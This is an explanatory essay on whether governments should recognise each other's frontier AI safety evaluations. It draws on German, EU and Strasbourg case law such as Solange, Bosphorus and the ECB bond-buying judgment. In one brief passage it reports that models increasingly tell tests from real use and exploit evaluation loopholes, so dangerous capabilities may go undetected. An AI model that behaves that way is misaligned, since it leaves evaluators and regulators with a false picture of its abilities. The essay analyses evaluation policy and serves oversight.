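# Conditional mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations between rival jurisdictions

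## What it would mean to recognise another state's AI evaluation

Under mutual recognition, two jurisdictions accept each other's tests, certificates or decisions in place of their own. Aviation regulators do this with aircraft designs, and European courts do it with arrest warrants. Governments that test advanced AI models now face a similar choice between relying on another government's tests of a model and repeating them. The jurisdiction that did the evaluation is the *home* jurisdiction, and the one deciding whether to rely on it is the *host*. *Recognition* means that the host treats the home evaluation as sufficient for a decision it would otherwise base on its own evaluation.

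### Who tests frontier models, and how

A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of what a highly capable AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. In many evaluations, the model answers a set of questions, and a program or a second AI model marks the answers. Others take more work. In a red-team test, specialists try to get past the model's safeguards. An uplift study compares how well one group of people does a task with the model's help and how well another does it with only an internet search.

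Developers test their own models, and many have published frameworks that set out how they will respond to the results. For example, a company commits to tighter security and monitoring if its model gives novices meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It also found that outsiders had done little to check whether companies followed their frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists.

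A few non-profit organisations outside the AI developers test models. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio looks for biological risk, and Transluce examines models' internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimated that these organisations and their government counterparts together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

The government counterparts are *safety institutes*, a term that covers any government body testing advanced AI models, whatever its official name. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described all three as technical bodies without regulatory powers, which had to negotiate with companies for access to their models. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the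 American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unlike these institutes, the European Union's AI Office also enforces a law, the EU AI Act.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

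A model's score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator puts into prompts, tools and settings to bring out the model's full ability. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's first guidance document, recommends as a rule of thumb that evaluators tune their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and take the reported score only from the rest. Evaluators who skip the tuning may report that a model cannot do something it can do, while those who tune on the same questions they report will probably overstate its ability. Scores also vary between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and the same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it. A second government therefore needs to know the set-up behind a score before it can use the score.

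### Five things a host could recognise

A host jurisdiction could recognise the raw results, the method, the evaluator's competence, the safety conclusion, or the permission to release. Suppose a company in the home jurisdiction has built a model called Heron and wants to sell it in both jurisdictions. The home safety institute tests Heron on 300 questions about faults in virology experiments. Heron answers 62% correctly, while human specialists average 40%. The institute also tests Heron's content filters and concludes that the risk is acceptable while the filters are on. The home government then allows a public release.

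The host can accept only the raw results, which means treating the 62% as a fact about Heron in the home institute's set-up. It then doesn't need to run the 300 questions again.

The host can recognise the method of an evaluation, which means accepting that its questions, elicitation and marking measure what they are supposed to measure. It might adopt the method and still insist on running the test itself. NAAIMES members broadly agree that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for others to replicate the work, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. But complete openness would be dangerous in a case like Heron's, because a published set of hard virology questions could help someone who wants to cause harm and could leak into the training data of later models. The Canadian institute addresses this problem in *What information should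 AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. According to AISI's summary, it proposes being open about purpose and method while withholding the most sensitive material. The host may therefore have to accept a method that it has seen only in part.

A host can recognise an institute's *competence*, which means accepting results the institute has yet to produce. Product testing has long worked this way. National accreditation bodies vouch for laboratories and sign arrangements to accept one another's accreditations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, includes whether a country has signed one of these arrangements among its indicators of cross-border capacity. A signature is some evidence about a country's accreditation system in general, but weak evidence about whether anyone there can test a frontier model.

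To reach a safety conclusion such as "acceptable risk" from a score of 62%, a state needs a threshold and assumptions about who will use the model and what obstacles they will face. The guidance shared by NAAIMES's ten members covers how to produce a score but not how to interpret it, so it does not identify which scores should worry them.

*Permission to release* is an act of government, and a finding does not bring it about automatically. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on July 9, 2026. That kind of link between testing and release is uncommon. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper et al., Belfer Center, November 2026) reviews 449 evaluation reports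 by governments, academics and independent evaluators, and identifies 211 adverse findings that could be traced to a particular model or developer. Policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of these, and only one led to binding action. The count covers only what is public, so the true figure may be higher, but it would have to be very much higher before a finding could be treated as equivalent to a release decision.

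The host accepts the 62% figure for Heron and does not dispute the method or the institute. But it treats any model that outscores specialists in virology as high-risk, and the home institute tested the filters only in English, which few people in the host jurisdiction use. The host therefore rejects the safety conclusion, though it does not accuse the home institute of a mistake. Its law also requires a minister to consider how ready the country's hospitals are for an outbreak, which the home institute did not assess. The host allows the company to supply Heron only to vetted laboratories.

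The policy literature does not always distinguish these objects. In *Looking Ahead*, a brief on cooperation between AISI and the EU AI Office, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest that the two bodies "mutually recognise evaluation results", but their table lists this under the interpretation of evaluations, which is closer to recognising conclusions. In the same table, they advise each side to set risk thresholds to suit its own priorities and risk tolerance. The two suggestions are consistent only if "results" means the scores.

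### What recognition is not

With *information sharing*, the host receives the home institute's findings and may ignore them. With *joint testing*, two institutes examine the same model together and each draws its own conclusion. By early 2025 Britain had done this with Japan, Singapore and the United States, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. The 2024 partnership between the American and British governments offered some of both. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced aligned scientific approaches, possible staff exchanges and at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, the founding statement of NAAIMES similarly suggested that members might share information and exchange or jointly develop evaluations. All of these arrangements help governments to test, but recognition begins when one government skips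 a test because another has already run it.

*Harmonised rules* give both sides the same text to apply. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how the institutes could create a standard by agreeing on the steps for evaluating a topic, which each government then writes into its own regime. Even if the rules are identical, each government may insist on doing its own tests. Governments may also recognise each other's work despite different rules if they are satisfied that it gives *equivalent protection*, meaning protection comparable in substance and effect.

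*Delegation* goes further than recognition. Under delegation, once the home government clears Heron, the company may also sell it in the host jurisdiction, and the host has no say. A host that recognises an evaluation still makes its own decision, using someone else's evidence.

Recognition can also run in one direction. Araujo and colleagues report that in 2024 the Japanese institute planned to draw on evaluations by its foreign counterparts and had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. If Japan based decisions on those evaluations but the other governments did not rely on Japan's, that would be *unilateral* recognition. It becomes *mutual* when each side relies on the other. A mutual arrangement gives both governments something to lose, but it also creates pressure not to criticise, since a government that publicly doubts its partner's tests may have its own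 doubted in return.

### Why states might want it, and why they might refuse

The most obvious reason for recognition is that repeating tests takes money and staff time, and qualified staff are scarce. If a few hundred people do this work worldwide, ten governments running the same biology test on the same model use up time that could go to other tests. Institutes could specialise instead. Belfield imagines one concentrating on the inner workings of models while another studies whether they help people acquire dangerous biological skills. This saves effort only if each institute relies on the other's findings.

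Repeating a test also causes delay. A host that spends two months on it may finish after the developer has moved on to the next model, and in the meantime the host's own researchers and businesses cannot use the current one. According to Belfield, developers will not want to arrange access differently for every institute, supply the same information repeatedly, or go through many rounds of tests that yield the same evidence.

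The last benefit is security. Some evaluations need deep access to an unreleased model, perhaps to its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that every additional party with sensitive information gives attackers more opportunities. One thorough, well-secured evaluation may therefore be safer than five.

The quality of the evidence is a reason against recognition. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A second test by a different team is one of the few ways to catch such a miss, and recognition removes it. This argument is strongest where the second team would use different questions and elicitation methods, because only rerunning the first team's protocol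 would add much less.

Local conditions give a host another reason to hold back. AISI records that NAAIMES members accept that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, and want evaluations to take account of language and culture. Heron's filter, for example, was tested only in English. Better testing will not remove differences in risk tolerance. A government with weak hospitals may reasonably refuse a model that a government with strong ones accepts.

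Recognition can also reduce a host state's control. An institute that stops testing loses the skill to judge others' tests, and perhaps also its claim on early access to models. The home government may have a stake in its own company's sales, and a host that relies on home evaluations has to trust that this stake has not biased them, often without being able to check.

### The "as long as" formula

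Recognition can be *unconditional*, in which case the host relies on home evaluations whatever happens. It can also be *conditional*: it lasts only while stated conditions hold, and the host can suspend it when they fail. The conditional kind is an obvious candidate for governments that feel the force of both sets of reasons. European courts, deciding whether to review the acts of other legal systems, arrived at a version of it that carries over to AI evaluations in one sentence:

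> As long as the home jurisdiction's evaluations give protection equivalent to our own, we presume that each one is sufficient unless someone proves a failure that meets a stated threshold of seriousness. We keep the power to test for ourselves.

Conditional recognition has three parts. The *presumption of equivalence* is the assumption that the other system protects well enough, so anyone who challenges an evaluation bears the burden of proof. The *rebuttal threshold* is how serious a failure must be, and how well proved, to overturn the presumption. The *reserved power* is the host's authority to resume its own review.

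All three depend on which of the five objects the host has recognised. If it has recognised raw results, a challenger could rebut the presumption by rerunning the test and getting a very different score. If it has recognised safety conclusions, a rerun might not resolve the dispute, since the two sides could agree on the score but disagree about how dangerous the model is. To use the reserved power to resume review, a safety institute needs access to the model, computing power and people who still know how to run the test, whereas a court needs only a case and its judges.

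### Three degrees of rivalry

"Rival" can describe very different pairs of governments, and the formula meets different trouble with each.

The mildest rivals are *allies competing for control*. They broadly agree on the dangers and share some secrets, but each wants influence over the standards and early access to the models. The United States belongs to NAAIMES and helps to write its guidance. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that within the network CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" alongside good measurement science (NIST 2026). Allies may readily grant each other the presumption and then quarrel over the access needed to exercise the reserved power. The 2026 dispute over British testing made this a practical problem.

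*Regulators with different aims* may have no strategic conflict. The EU AI Office supervises compliance with the AI Act and can investigate infringements, while AISI exists to give the British government an empirical understanding of AI safety. An AISI test of what a model can do may omit something the AI Office needs to enforce the Act. For these regulators, the hard question is which evaluations count as equivalent. The same two governments can be rivals in both senses, depending on the model and the risk.

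*Strategic adversaries* each expect that the other might use a test, or a false report of one, to gain an advantage. The United States and China are the pair that matters most for frontier AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a background briefing for a policy dialogue in July 2026, judges that the two are moving further apart, and China is not a member of NAAIMES. Yet the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl that November, holds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A dangerous model can cross borders just as easily if an adversary built it. A host could hardly begin by presuming that an adversary's evaluations are sound. It would want proof first, probably one test at a time, and each side would have to let the other see enough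 of its models to provide that proof.

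## Germany's constitutional court and European law: the Solange cases

The "as long as" formula began with a dispute over a grain deposit. In the 1960s the European Communities, which later became the European Union, required cereal exporters to pay a deposit as a guarantee that they would use their export licences. A German trading company obtained a licence for 20,000 tonnes of corn semolina, used only part of it, and lost a deposit of 17,026.47 Deutschmarks. It sued in Frankfurt, and the case became a dispute over whether German judges could check European law against the rights in the German constitution, the Basic Law. *Solange* is German for "as long as", and lawyers use the word for the line of cases that followed.

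The Communities were the home jurisdiction here, with their own Court of Justice in Luxembourg to review their rules, and Germany was the host.

### 1974: a reason to review

The Frankfurt court first asked the Court of Justice, which upheld the deposit rules in December 1970 and held that national law could not override Community law. The Frankfurt judges still believed that the rules violated the Basic Law, so they referred the question to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In its *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), known as *Solange I*, five of the eight judges agreed to hear the question.

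The majority reasoned that the Basic Law allowed Germany to transfer powers to an international organisation, but not to let that organisation change the constitution's basic structure, which included its fundamental rights. The Communities had no directly elected parliament with legislative powers and no written catalogue of rights. The majority conceded that the Court of Justice had been favourable to rights, but thought that case law alone could not give lasting certainty. As long as Community law lacked a catalogue of rights that a parliament had adopted and that matched the Basic Law's, a German court that saw a conflict between Community law and the Basic Law's fundamental rights had to refer it to the constitutional court.

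This power had limits from the start. A German court had to consult the Court of Justice first. The constitutional court would at most forbid German authorities to apply a European rule; it would never declare the rule invalid. The majority also described the difficulty as temporary. In this first use of the power, all eight judges upheld the deposit rules, and the company lost its money.

Justices Rupp, Hirsch and Wand would have ruled the case inadmissible because they thought Germany had given up this kind of review when it joined the Communities. They agreed that Germany could hand powers only to a body that protected core rights, but they thought the Communities already protected them, because the Court of Justice treated those rights as general principles of law and people could enforce them in court. They did not think the rights had to be listed in a written catalogue. They warned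 that if each member state applied its own constitution, the same European rule would hold in some countries and not in others. They also saw no real difference between striking a rule down and forbidding every German authority to apply it.

Both sides wanted equivalent protection but disagreed about what would prove it. The majority wanted a text backed by a parliament, while the dissenters would accept a record of decisions. The majority's standard was very hard to meet. The majority had complained that the Communities' law-making institutions were not fully accountable to an elected parliament, and Mayer (2025) points out in *A Parallel Legal Universe* that, taken literally, this is still true. He suggests that the judges either misunderstood how European legislation worked or deliberately asked for something impossible.

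The European Commission, the Communities' executive, considered legal action against Germany. According to Mayer, German government files show that the matter ended with a November 1975 letter in which the Commission's president wrote that he expected the danger never to materialise.

### 1986: a reason not to review

Twelve years later the court had occasion to reconsider, when an importer of preserved mushrooms complained that European rules infringed its rights under the Basic Law. The authorities had refused it a licence to import 1,000 tons from Taiwan under these rules, which protected the market, and the Court of Justice had upheld them. In its *Solange II-decision* (1986), the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously rejected the complaint without deciding whether the importer was right about the rules.

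In its early years the Court of Justice had refused to consider arguments based on German constitutional rights. By 1986 it was protecting property, the freedom to pursue a trade, religious freedom and the right to a hearing. It was also testing European measures for *proportionality*, broadly whether a measure goes further than its purpose justifies. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission had jointly declared in 1977 that they would respect fundamental rights, and by 1986 every member state had joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

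None of this was a catalogue of rights enacted by a European parliament, so the court read its old condition generously. National parliaments had approved the Convention and the European Parliament had adopted the 1977 declaration, and the judges accepted these acts as sufficient parliamentary recognition of a catalogue. They also said that the 1974 order's remarks about the missing legislature had only described the Communities at the time and were not meant as a requirement. That reading is strained, given how prominently the 1974 majority had complained about the missing legislature, but without some such reading Germany would have been stuck with a condition that nobody could meet.

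The judges admitted that European protection might still have gaps, but they gave more weight to the Court of Justice's position in principle and what it did in practice. They also considered whether its judges were independent and had the power to decide questions of fact and law, and whether people could get a proper hearing. Their standard was protection "substantially similar" to what the Basic Law unconditionally required.

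In 1974 Germany's constitutional court held that German judges could review European law as long as its protection of rights fell short. In 1986 the court said it would *not* review European law as long as that protection remained generally effective and substantially similar. The court kept its power of review in both decisions, but the 1986 decision presumed that the protection was good enough and required challengers to show otherwise, where previously the defenders of European law had to prove it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg later adopted a similar presumption.

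### Bananas and the general decline

*Solange II* left a practical question open. How bad would European protection have to get before the German court stepped back in?

A dispute over banana imports settled the question. Until 1993 Germany could import a large quota of bananas duty-free (1.371 million tonnes in 1992). A new European regime then favoured fruit from the Communities and from certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Importers of other bananas, mostly from Latin America, had to pay 100 ecus (the European currency unit) per tonne within a quota and 850 ecus beyond it. Nineteen companies in the Atlanta group, which had imported an average of 410,000 tonnes of such bananas a year, went to court. The Court of Justice upheld the regime. The Frankfurt administrative court, which had also started *Solange I*, thought the regime unconstitutional and referred it to the constitutional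 court in 1996.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the referral without considering its merits. In its *Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000* (2000), the court held that a challenger must show in detail that European law no longer *generally* ensures the required protection. This requires comparing German and European protection as the court had done in 1986. The two did not have to be identical in every area, so it was not enough to show that one European regulation treated one group of importers badly.

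After the referral, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must take whatever transitional measures it judged necessary for importers hit hard by the new regime. The Federal Constitutional Court pointed this out to the Frankfurt court, which maintained its referral anyway, giving the constitutional judges another reason for impatience. They saw the ruling as evidence that the European system could correct its own mistakes.

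Mayer describes the resulting test as a structural decline in protection, which a challenger must demonstrate before the court will hear the case. This very high threshold works tolerably well for banana imports, because a wrong decision about quotas costs some companies money and a later court can correct it. It would be ill suited to a frontier model. Suppose that the home institute's tests of Heron missed its ability to help make a virus more transmissible. An expert in the host jurisdiction who proved this would have shown one failure rather than a general decline, so her evidence would not reopen the question under this test. Heron might already have caused harm by the time there were enough failures to establish a pattern.

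### Acts beyond Europe's powers

In its Maastricht judgment of 1993, which concerned the treaty that created the European Union, the court announced that it would separately review whether European bodies had exceeded their powers. The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty, a rule known as *conferral*. An act outside those powers is *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". The *Solange II* presumption does not settle such cases, because a European body could respect everyone's rights and still act ultra vires.

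Mayer thinks ultra vires review was a real departure. In *Solange I* the majority had left the meaning of European law to the Court of Justice and the meaning of the Basic Law to the German court. Ultra vires review departs from that division because German judges have to interpret the European treaties to decide whether a European body has stayed within them.

The leading case on the limits of this power concerned a car-parts supplier. To get older unemployed people back into work, Germany had allowed employers to hire anyone over 52 on a fixed-term contract without giving a reason. The supplier hired 13 people this way, including a helper in brake-pad production. In 2005 the Court of Justice held in a different case, *Mangold*, that the German rule discriminated by age, even though Germany's deadline for complying with the relevant European directive had not yet passed. Germany's Federal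 Labour Court followed *Mangold* and ruled for the helper. The supplier complained that the European judges had no power to invent the principle they had relied on.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010), known as *Honeywell*, rejected the complaint and set out when the court would intervene. The European breach must be manifest, and it must shift the balance of powers against the member states in a structurally significant way. Before the German court finds a breach, the Court of Justice must have had a chance to rule on the question. The judges also said the Court of Justice has a "right to tolerance of error", so where ordinary legal reasoning could lead to more than one answer, the German court will not replace the European answer with its own.

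The judges left open whether *Mangold* was correctly reasoned, because even a flawed ruling would not have shifted powers enough to justify rejecting it. They usefully separated two questions that people often confuse, whether the other side made a mistake and whether the mistake justifies ending reliance on that side.

By then the court was known for making threats. In *Constitutional Ultra Vires Review of European Acts Only Under Exceptional Circumstances*, a note on *Honeywell*, Möllers recalls that observers of the court's earlier Lisbon treaty judgment had wondered whether it would again fail to act on its threats.

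### Constitutional identity, case by case

The court's other reserve protects *constitutional identity*, the small core of the Basic Law, including human dignity, that not even the German parliament may amend. The court can invoke this reserve without first finding a general decline in the EU's protection of fundamental rights.

A Florence court had sentenced an American citizen in his absence to 30 years in prison for drug offences and membership of a criminal organisation, in a judgment that became final in 1992. German police arrested him in 2014 on a European arrest warrant, a request from one EU state to another to hand someone over with few checks. He said he had known nothing of the trial and that an Italian appeal court would normally not hear new evidence. The Italian prosecutors had ticked a box on the form promising him information about a retrial or appeal, but had left blank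 the number of days he would have to ask for one. The Düsseldorf court asked for further assurances, received some, and approved the extradition. It considered a hearing of fresh evidence "in any case not impossible".

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) reversed the Düsseldorf court's decision and sent the case back. The judges held that the state may punish only people whose guilt it has properly established, and that this principle belongs to constitutional identity. They promised to protect that identity "in every individual case", but demanded more detailed arguments from anyone who invoked it. How far a German court must investigate depends on the evidence that the person presents. According to a commentary on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, European law did not prevent the Düsseldorf court from checking whether the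 man could present new evidence in Italy.

Sarmiento (2016), in *Awakenings*, called the decision the first use of identity review in a case that EU law covered completely. Mayer saw it as the court's way of returning to individual rights cases after the banana order had shut them out. The two readings are compatible. The result is a two-level system in which the host presumes that the home jurisdiction generally protects rights but still checks individual cases for a few failures it will not tolerate. The second level would cover the virologist's evidence about Heron, provided the host had already listed help with dangerous biology among those failures.

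### The bond-buying judgment of 2020

The German court had reserved powers against European institutions for decades before it first found, on 5 May 2020, that one of them had exceeded its mandate.

The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds since 2015 to raise inflation. Several groups of German citizens complained that the ECB was making economic policy, a power the member states had largely kept for themselves. The constitutional court followed the *Honeywell* procedure and put its questions to the Court of Justice in 2017. In the *Weiss* judgment of December 2018, the Court of Justice upheld the programme.

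The German judges refused, by seven votes to one, to follow *Weiss*. They thought the Court of Justice had accepted the ECB's stated aim without weighing the programme's side effects on savers, house prices and government debt, so its proportionality test could not keep the ECB within its powers. They considered the reasoning so incomprehensible that *Weiss* was itself ultra vires (beyond the Court of Justice's powers) and did not bind them. They held that the ECB's decisions were ultra vires too, because the bank had not shown that it had balanced those effects against its monetary aims. They did not find that the ECB was illegally financing governments, which had been the more controversial accusation.

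The court ruled that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part after a transitional period of at most three months, unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing in a comprehensible way that the programme was proportionate.

This is hard to reconcile with the tolerance of error that the court had promised ten years earlier. A Grand Chamber in Luxembourg had examined the programme and found no breach at all, so it is awkward to call the breach manifest. The better argument for the German judges is that they objected to missing reasons, and that a court is hardly reviewing a body if it accepts that body's account of its own aims. A host might have the same objection to a safety evaluation that repeats the developer's description of its safeguards.

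The ECB answers to the Court of Justice and could not take orders from a national court, so it responded indirectly. The Governing Council discussed the programme's costs and benefits in early June 2020 and published an account of the discussion. The ECB also allowed the Bundesbank to pass documents, some confidential, to the German government and parliament. In early July the Bundestag, the lower house, voted by a large majority that the ECB had met the requirements, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. Some of the complainants asked the constitutional court to enforce its judgment. The court refused in April 2021, leaving the government and the Bundestag wide discretion to judge whether the ECB's explanation was good enough.

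The crisis might have split the euro area's monetary policy, but it ended when the ECB supplied documents explaining its purchase programme, which it left unchanged. The documents went through an intermediary to people who wanted to be satisfied, and nobody had to concede who was in charge. This worked because the German court had asked for something the ECB could supply within three months. A demand to cancel the purchases would have left much less room for compromise.

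The Commission still thought the precedent dangerous and opened infringement proceedings against Germany in June 2021. It closed them that December after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice, and promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another such finding. The government could not guarantee this, because it cannot tell the constitutional court how to rule. Even so, in December 2022 the court dismissed complaints against the EU's borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund.

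### Did the threat improve European rights protection?

Admirers of the *Solange* cases say the German court's pressure was productive. In their account, the court identified a defect in 1974, European institutions repaired it, and the court stepped back in 1986. The timing is broadly consistent with this account, since the joint declaration on rights came three years after *Solange I*, and much of the case law the court relied on in 1986 dates from between the two decisions.

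The Federal Constitutional Court itself identified *Nold* as the essential step in improving rights protection. In that judgment, the Court of Justice said that it could not allow measures incompatible with rights recognised in the member states' constitutions. It gave the judgment on 14 May 1974, fifteen days before *Solange I*, so *Solange I* cannot have caused the most important improvement. The German dissenters cited *Nold*, and the majority knew about it when it set its condition.

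German pressure may still have mattered, because it began before the order. Mayer reports evidence that the Court of Justice used its 1970 ruling on the grain deposit to answer Hans Heinrich Rupp, a German law professor who had attacked the primacy of European law in a lecture in nearby Trier that January. In the same ruling, the court said that respect for fundamental rights formed part of the law it protected. The European judges knew that German lawyers were unwilling to accept primacy without protection for these rights, and the Frankfurt court's second referral in 1971 made the risk of German resistance concrete. The prospect of such resistance probably influenced the European judges for some years before the order put the threat in writing.

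The formal condition, a written catalogue of rights, had much less effect. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding only in December 2009, 23 years after the German court had stopped insisting on such a catalogue.

### Did it license defiance? The Polish test

Critics argue instead that if one respected court may decide for itself when European law stops binding, other courts will do the same with worse motives. The dissenting judges in 1974 had already warned of fragmentation, and events in Poland later seemed to prove them right.

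From 2015 Poland's Law and Justice government remade the country's courts, and the Court of Justice repeatedly found that the changes undermined judicial independence. In May 2020 Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki praised the PSPP judgment as one of the most important in the EU's history. In March 2021 he asked Poland's Constitutional Tribunal to rule on the conflict. The Tribunal held in case K 3/21, on 7 October 2021, that central provisions of the EU Treaty, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, were incompatible with the Polish constitution. These included the article on effective judicial protection, insofar as it allowed Polish courts to examine the legality of judges' appointments.

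Like the German court in PSPP, the Polish Tribunal denied that the Court of Justice had the last word, but it observed hardly any of the German court's restraints. It did not ask the Court of Justice for a ruling first. It attacked treaty provisions central to the EU legal order, whereas the German court had objected to the reasons for one programme. The EU could comply only by giving up its demand for independent courts. The Polish case also began with the head of government, who asked for a ruling that would protect his own reforms, whereas private citizens had brought the German case against their government's wishes.

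The Tribunal's membership was also a problem. In 2015 the new parliamentary majority filled three seats that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled. In *Xero Flor v. Poland*, five months before the Tribunal's judgment in K 3/21, the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel including one of these judges was not a tribunal established by law.

The PSPP judgment did harm by giving the Polish government a respectable comparison, but it is unlikely to have caused the Polish ruling. A government determined to escape review would have found another argument. The dispute over the judges was already years old by 2020, and the Polish Tribunal had asserted the supremacy of the Polish constitution in its 2005 ruling on Poland's accession to the EU.

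The Commission sued Poland over K 3/21 and an earlier ruling by the same Tribunal. The new Polish government that took office in December 2023 did not defend the rulings. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled for the Commission (C-448/23). It held that the Tribunal had breached the primacy of EU law and the binding force of the Court's judgments, and that a member state cannot use its constitutional identity to escape the common values it accepted on joining. It also found that the Tribunal was no longer an independent and impartial court established by law, because three of its judges and its president had been irregularly appointed.

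The finding about appointments has no German counterpart, but the finding about primacy also applies to Germany. The Court of Justice held that a national court may not decide on its own that a European institution has exceeded its powers, but must refer the question to the Court of Justice and accept the answer. On that view, the German judges were entitled to ask their questions in 2017 but not to reject the reply in 2020, however careful their procedure. The German court has never accepted this. The two courts have lived with the disagreement for half a century, largely because the German court has so rarely acted on its position.

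## Courts facing international bodies: Bosphorus and Kadi

The UN Security Council can order every member state to freeze a person's money or seize an aircraft. In Europe, the EU usually turns such an order into a regulation, which a national authority then carries out. Anyone challenging the result needs a court willing to review a measure even though it implements a higher body's decision. Bosphorus, a Turkish airline, lost its case in 2005 because the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg trusted the EU to protect rights. Kadi, a Saudi businessman, won in 2008 and again in 2013 because the EU's own Court of Justice in Luxembourg did not trust the Security Council to protect them.

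### An aircraft in Dublin

In April 1992 Bosphorus Airways, a new charter company, leased its whole fleet, two Boeing 737s, from Yugoslav Airlines for four years. A year later the Security Council, responding to the war in the former Yugoslavia, told states to impound aircraft in which a person or company from Serbia and Montenegro held a majority or controlling interest. A European regulation imposed the same requirement. In May 1993 one of the aircraft flew to Dublin for maintenance. Bosphorus paid the $250,000 bill, but the Irish authorities stopped the aircraft while it was waiting for permission to take off.

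Nobody accused Bosphorus of helping the Yugoslav government, and both sides accepted in court that the lease was genuine. The Irish High Court ruled in 1994 that the regulation did not cover the aircraft. The Irish Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled in 1996 that it did. Meanwhile the Security Council had suspended the sanctions, except for aircraft that states had already impounded, so Yugoslav Airlines could fly again but the aircraft it had leased to Bosphorus, a Turkish company, stayed on the ground. Irish judges eventually released the aircraft because the minister had delayed too long over a second ground for holding it. By then Bosphorus had lost about three years of its four-year lease.

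The company complained that Ireland had violated its right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005), the Strasbourg court held that Ireland remained responsible for what its officials did, even when European law required it, because otherwise states could escape the Convention by handing their powers to an international organisation. But the judges also wanted such organisations to work, so they adopted a presumption much like the one Germany's constitutional court had adopted in *Solange II*. A state that only carries out its legal obligations to an organisation is presumed to comply with the Convention as long as the organisation's protection of rights is at least equivalent to the Convention's, though no finding of equivalence is final.

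The judges required an organisation to have both substantive guarantees, meaning the rights themselves, and a mechanism for enforcing them. The EU easily met the first requirement because the Court of Justice treated respect for rights as a condition of the lawfulness of European acts and drew heavily on the Convention. The mechanism was more doubtful because individuals had only limited access to the Court of Justice. The judges accepted it because people could go to their national courts, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice.

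A challenger can rebut the presumption by showing that protection was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case. One sufficiently serious failure is therefore enough, whereas the German court's test requires a general decline in protection. In *Bosphorus*, the judges dealt with rebuttal in two short paragraphs. They considered the purpose of the sanctions and the Luxembourg court's ruling, found no dysfunction in the control mechanism, and unanimously decided for Ireland.

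The presumption also applies only where the state had *no discretion*. Ireland had none, because the regulation bound it directly and its Supreme Court had to refer the question and follow the answer. Where a state has a choice, it is fully responsible for that choice. If a treaty obliged the host government to accept the home institute's score for Heron, the presumption could cover accepting the score, but not the host's own decision about which laboratories may use the model.

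The EU had to disclose very little to earn this deference because its treaties and judgments were already public. The Strasbourg judges could examine the whole system without asking for new documents. A safety institute that keeps its test questions and elicitation methods confidential has a much weaker claim to deference.

### A lower standard for one organisation?

Six of the seventeen judges agreed that Ireland should win but objected to the reasoning. In a joint opinion, they accepted that the EU increasingly protected rights, but thought the majority had approved the system in the abstract when it should have weighed the company's loss against the public interest. The Convention sets only a minimum, and the six warned of double standards if the court stepped in against EU states only when protection fell *manifestly* below it, because states outside the EU would face a stricter test.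 They also did not think the EU's internal check could replace an external one. National judges ask the Court of Justice for an interpretation before they decide a case, whereas an individual complains afterwards to Strasbourg, a court outside the EU system.

Judge Georg Ress, writing separately, thought the court could have reached the same result without any presumption. He complained that the majority had examined the EU's procedures but barely considered what the Court of Justice had decided about property. He wanted the court to assess equivalence separately for each right. He also suggested that protection could be "manifestly deficient" if the Court of Justice lacked the power to hear a case, interpreted its rules on access too narrowly, or departed from settled Strasbourg case law.

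Ress's point about separate rights applies well to AI. An institute may be excellent at testing biological risks but have hardly any experience testing for deception. If a host declares the institute "equivalent" without saying for which tests, its deception tests will gain credibility from its work on biological risks.

### *Michaud*: the court nobody asked

The presumption first failed because a French court could have referred a case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg but did not. European directives against money laundering required lawyers to report certain suspicious transactions. Patrick Michaud, a French lawyer, argued that this violated the confidentiality he owed his clients. In 2010 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected his challenge and refused to refer it.

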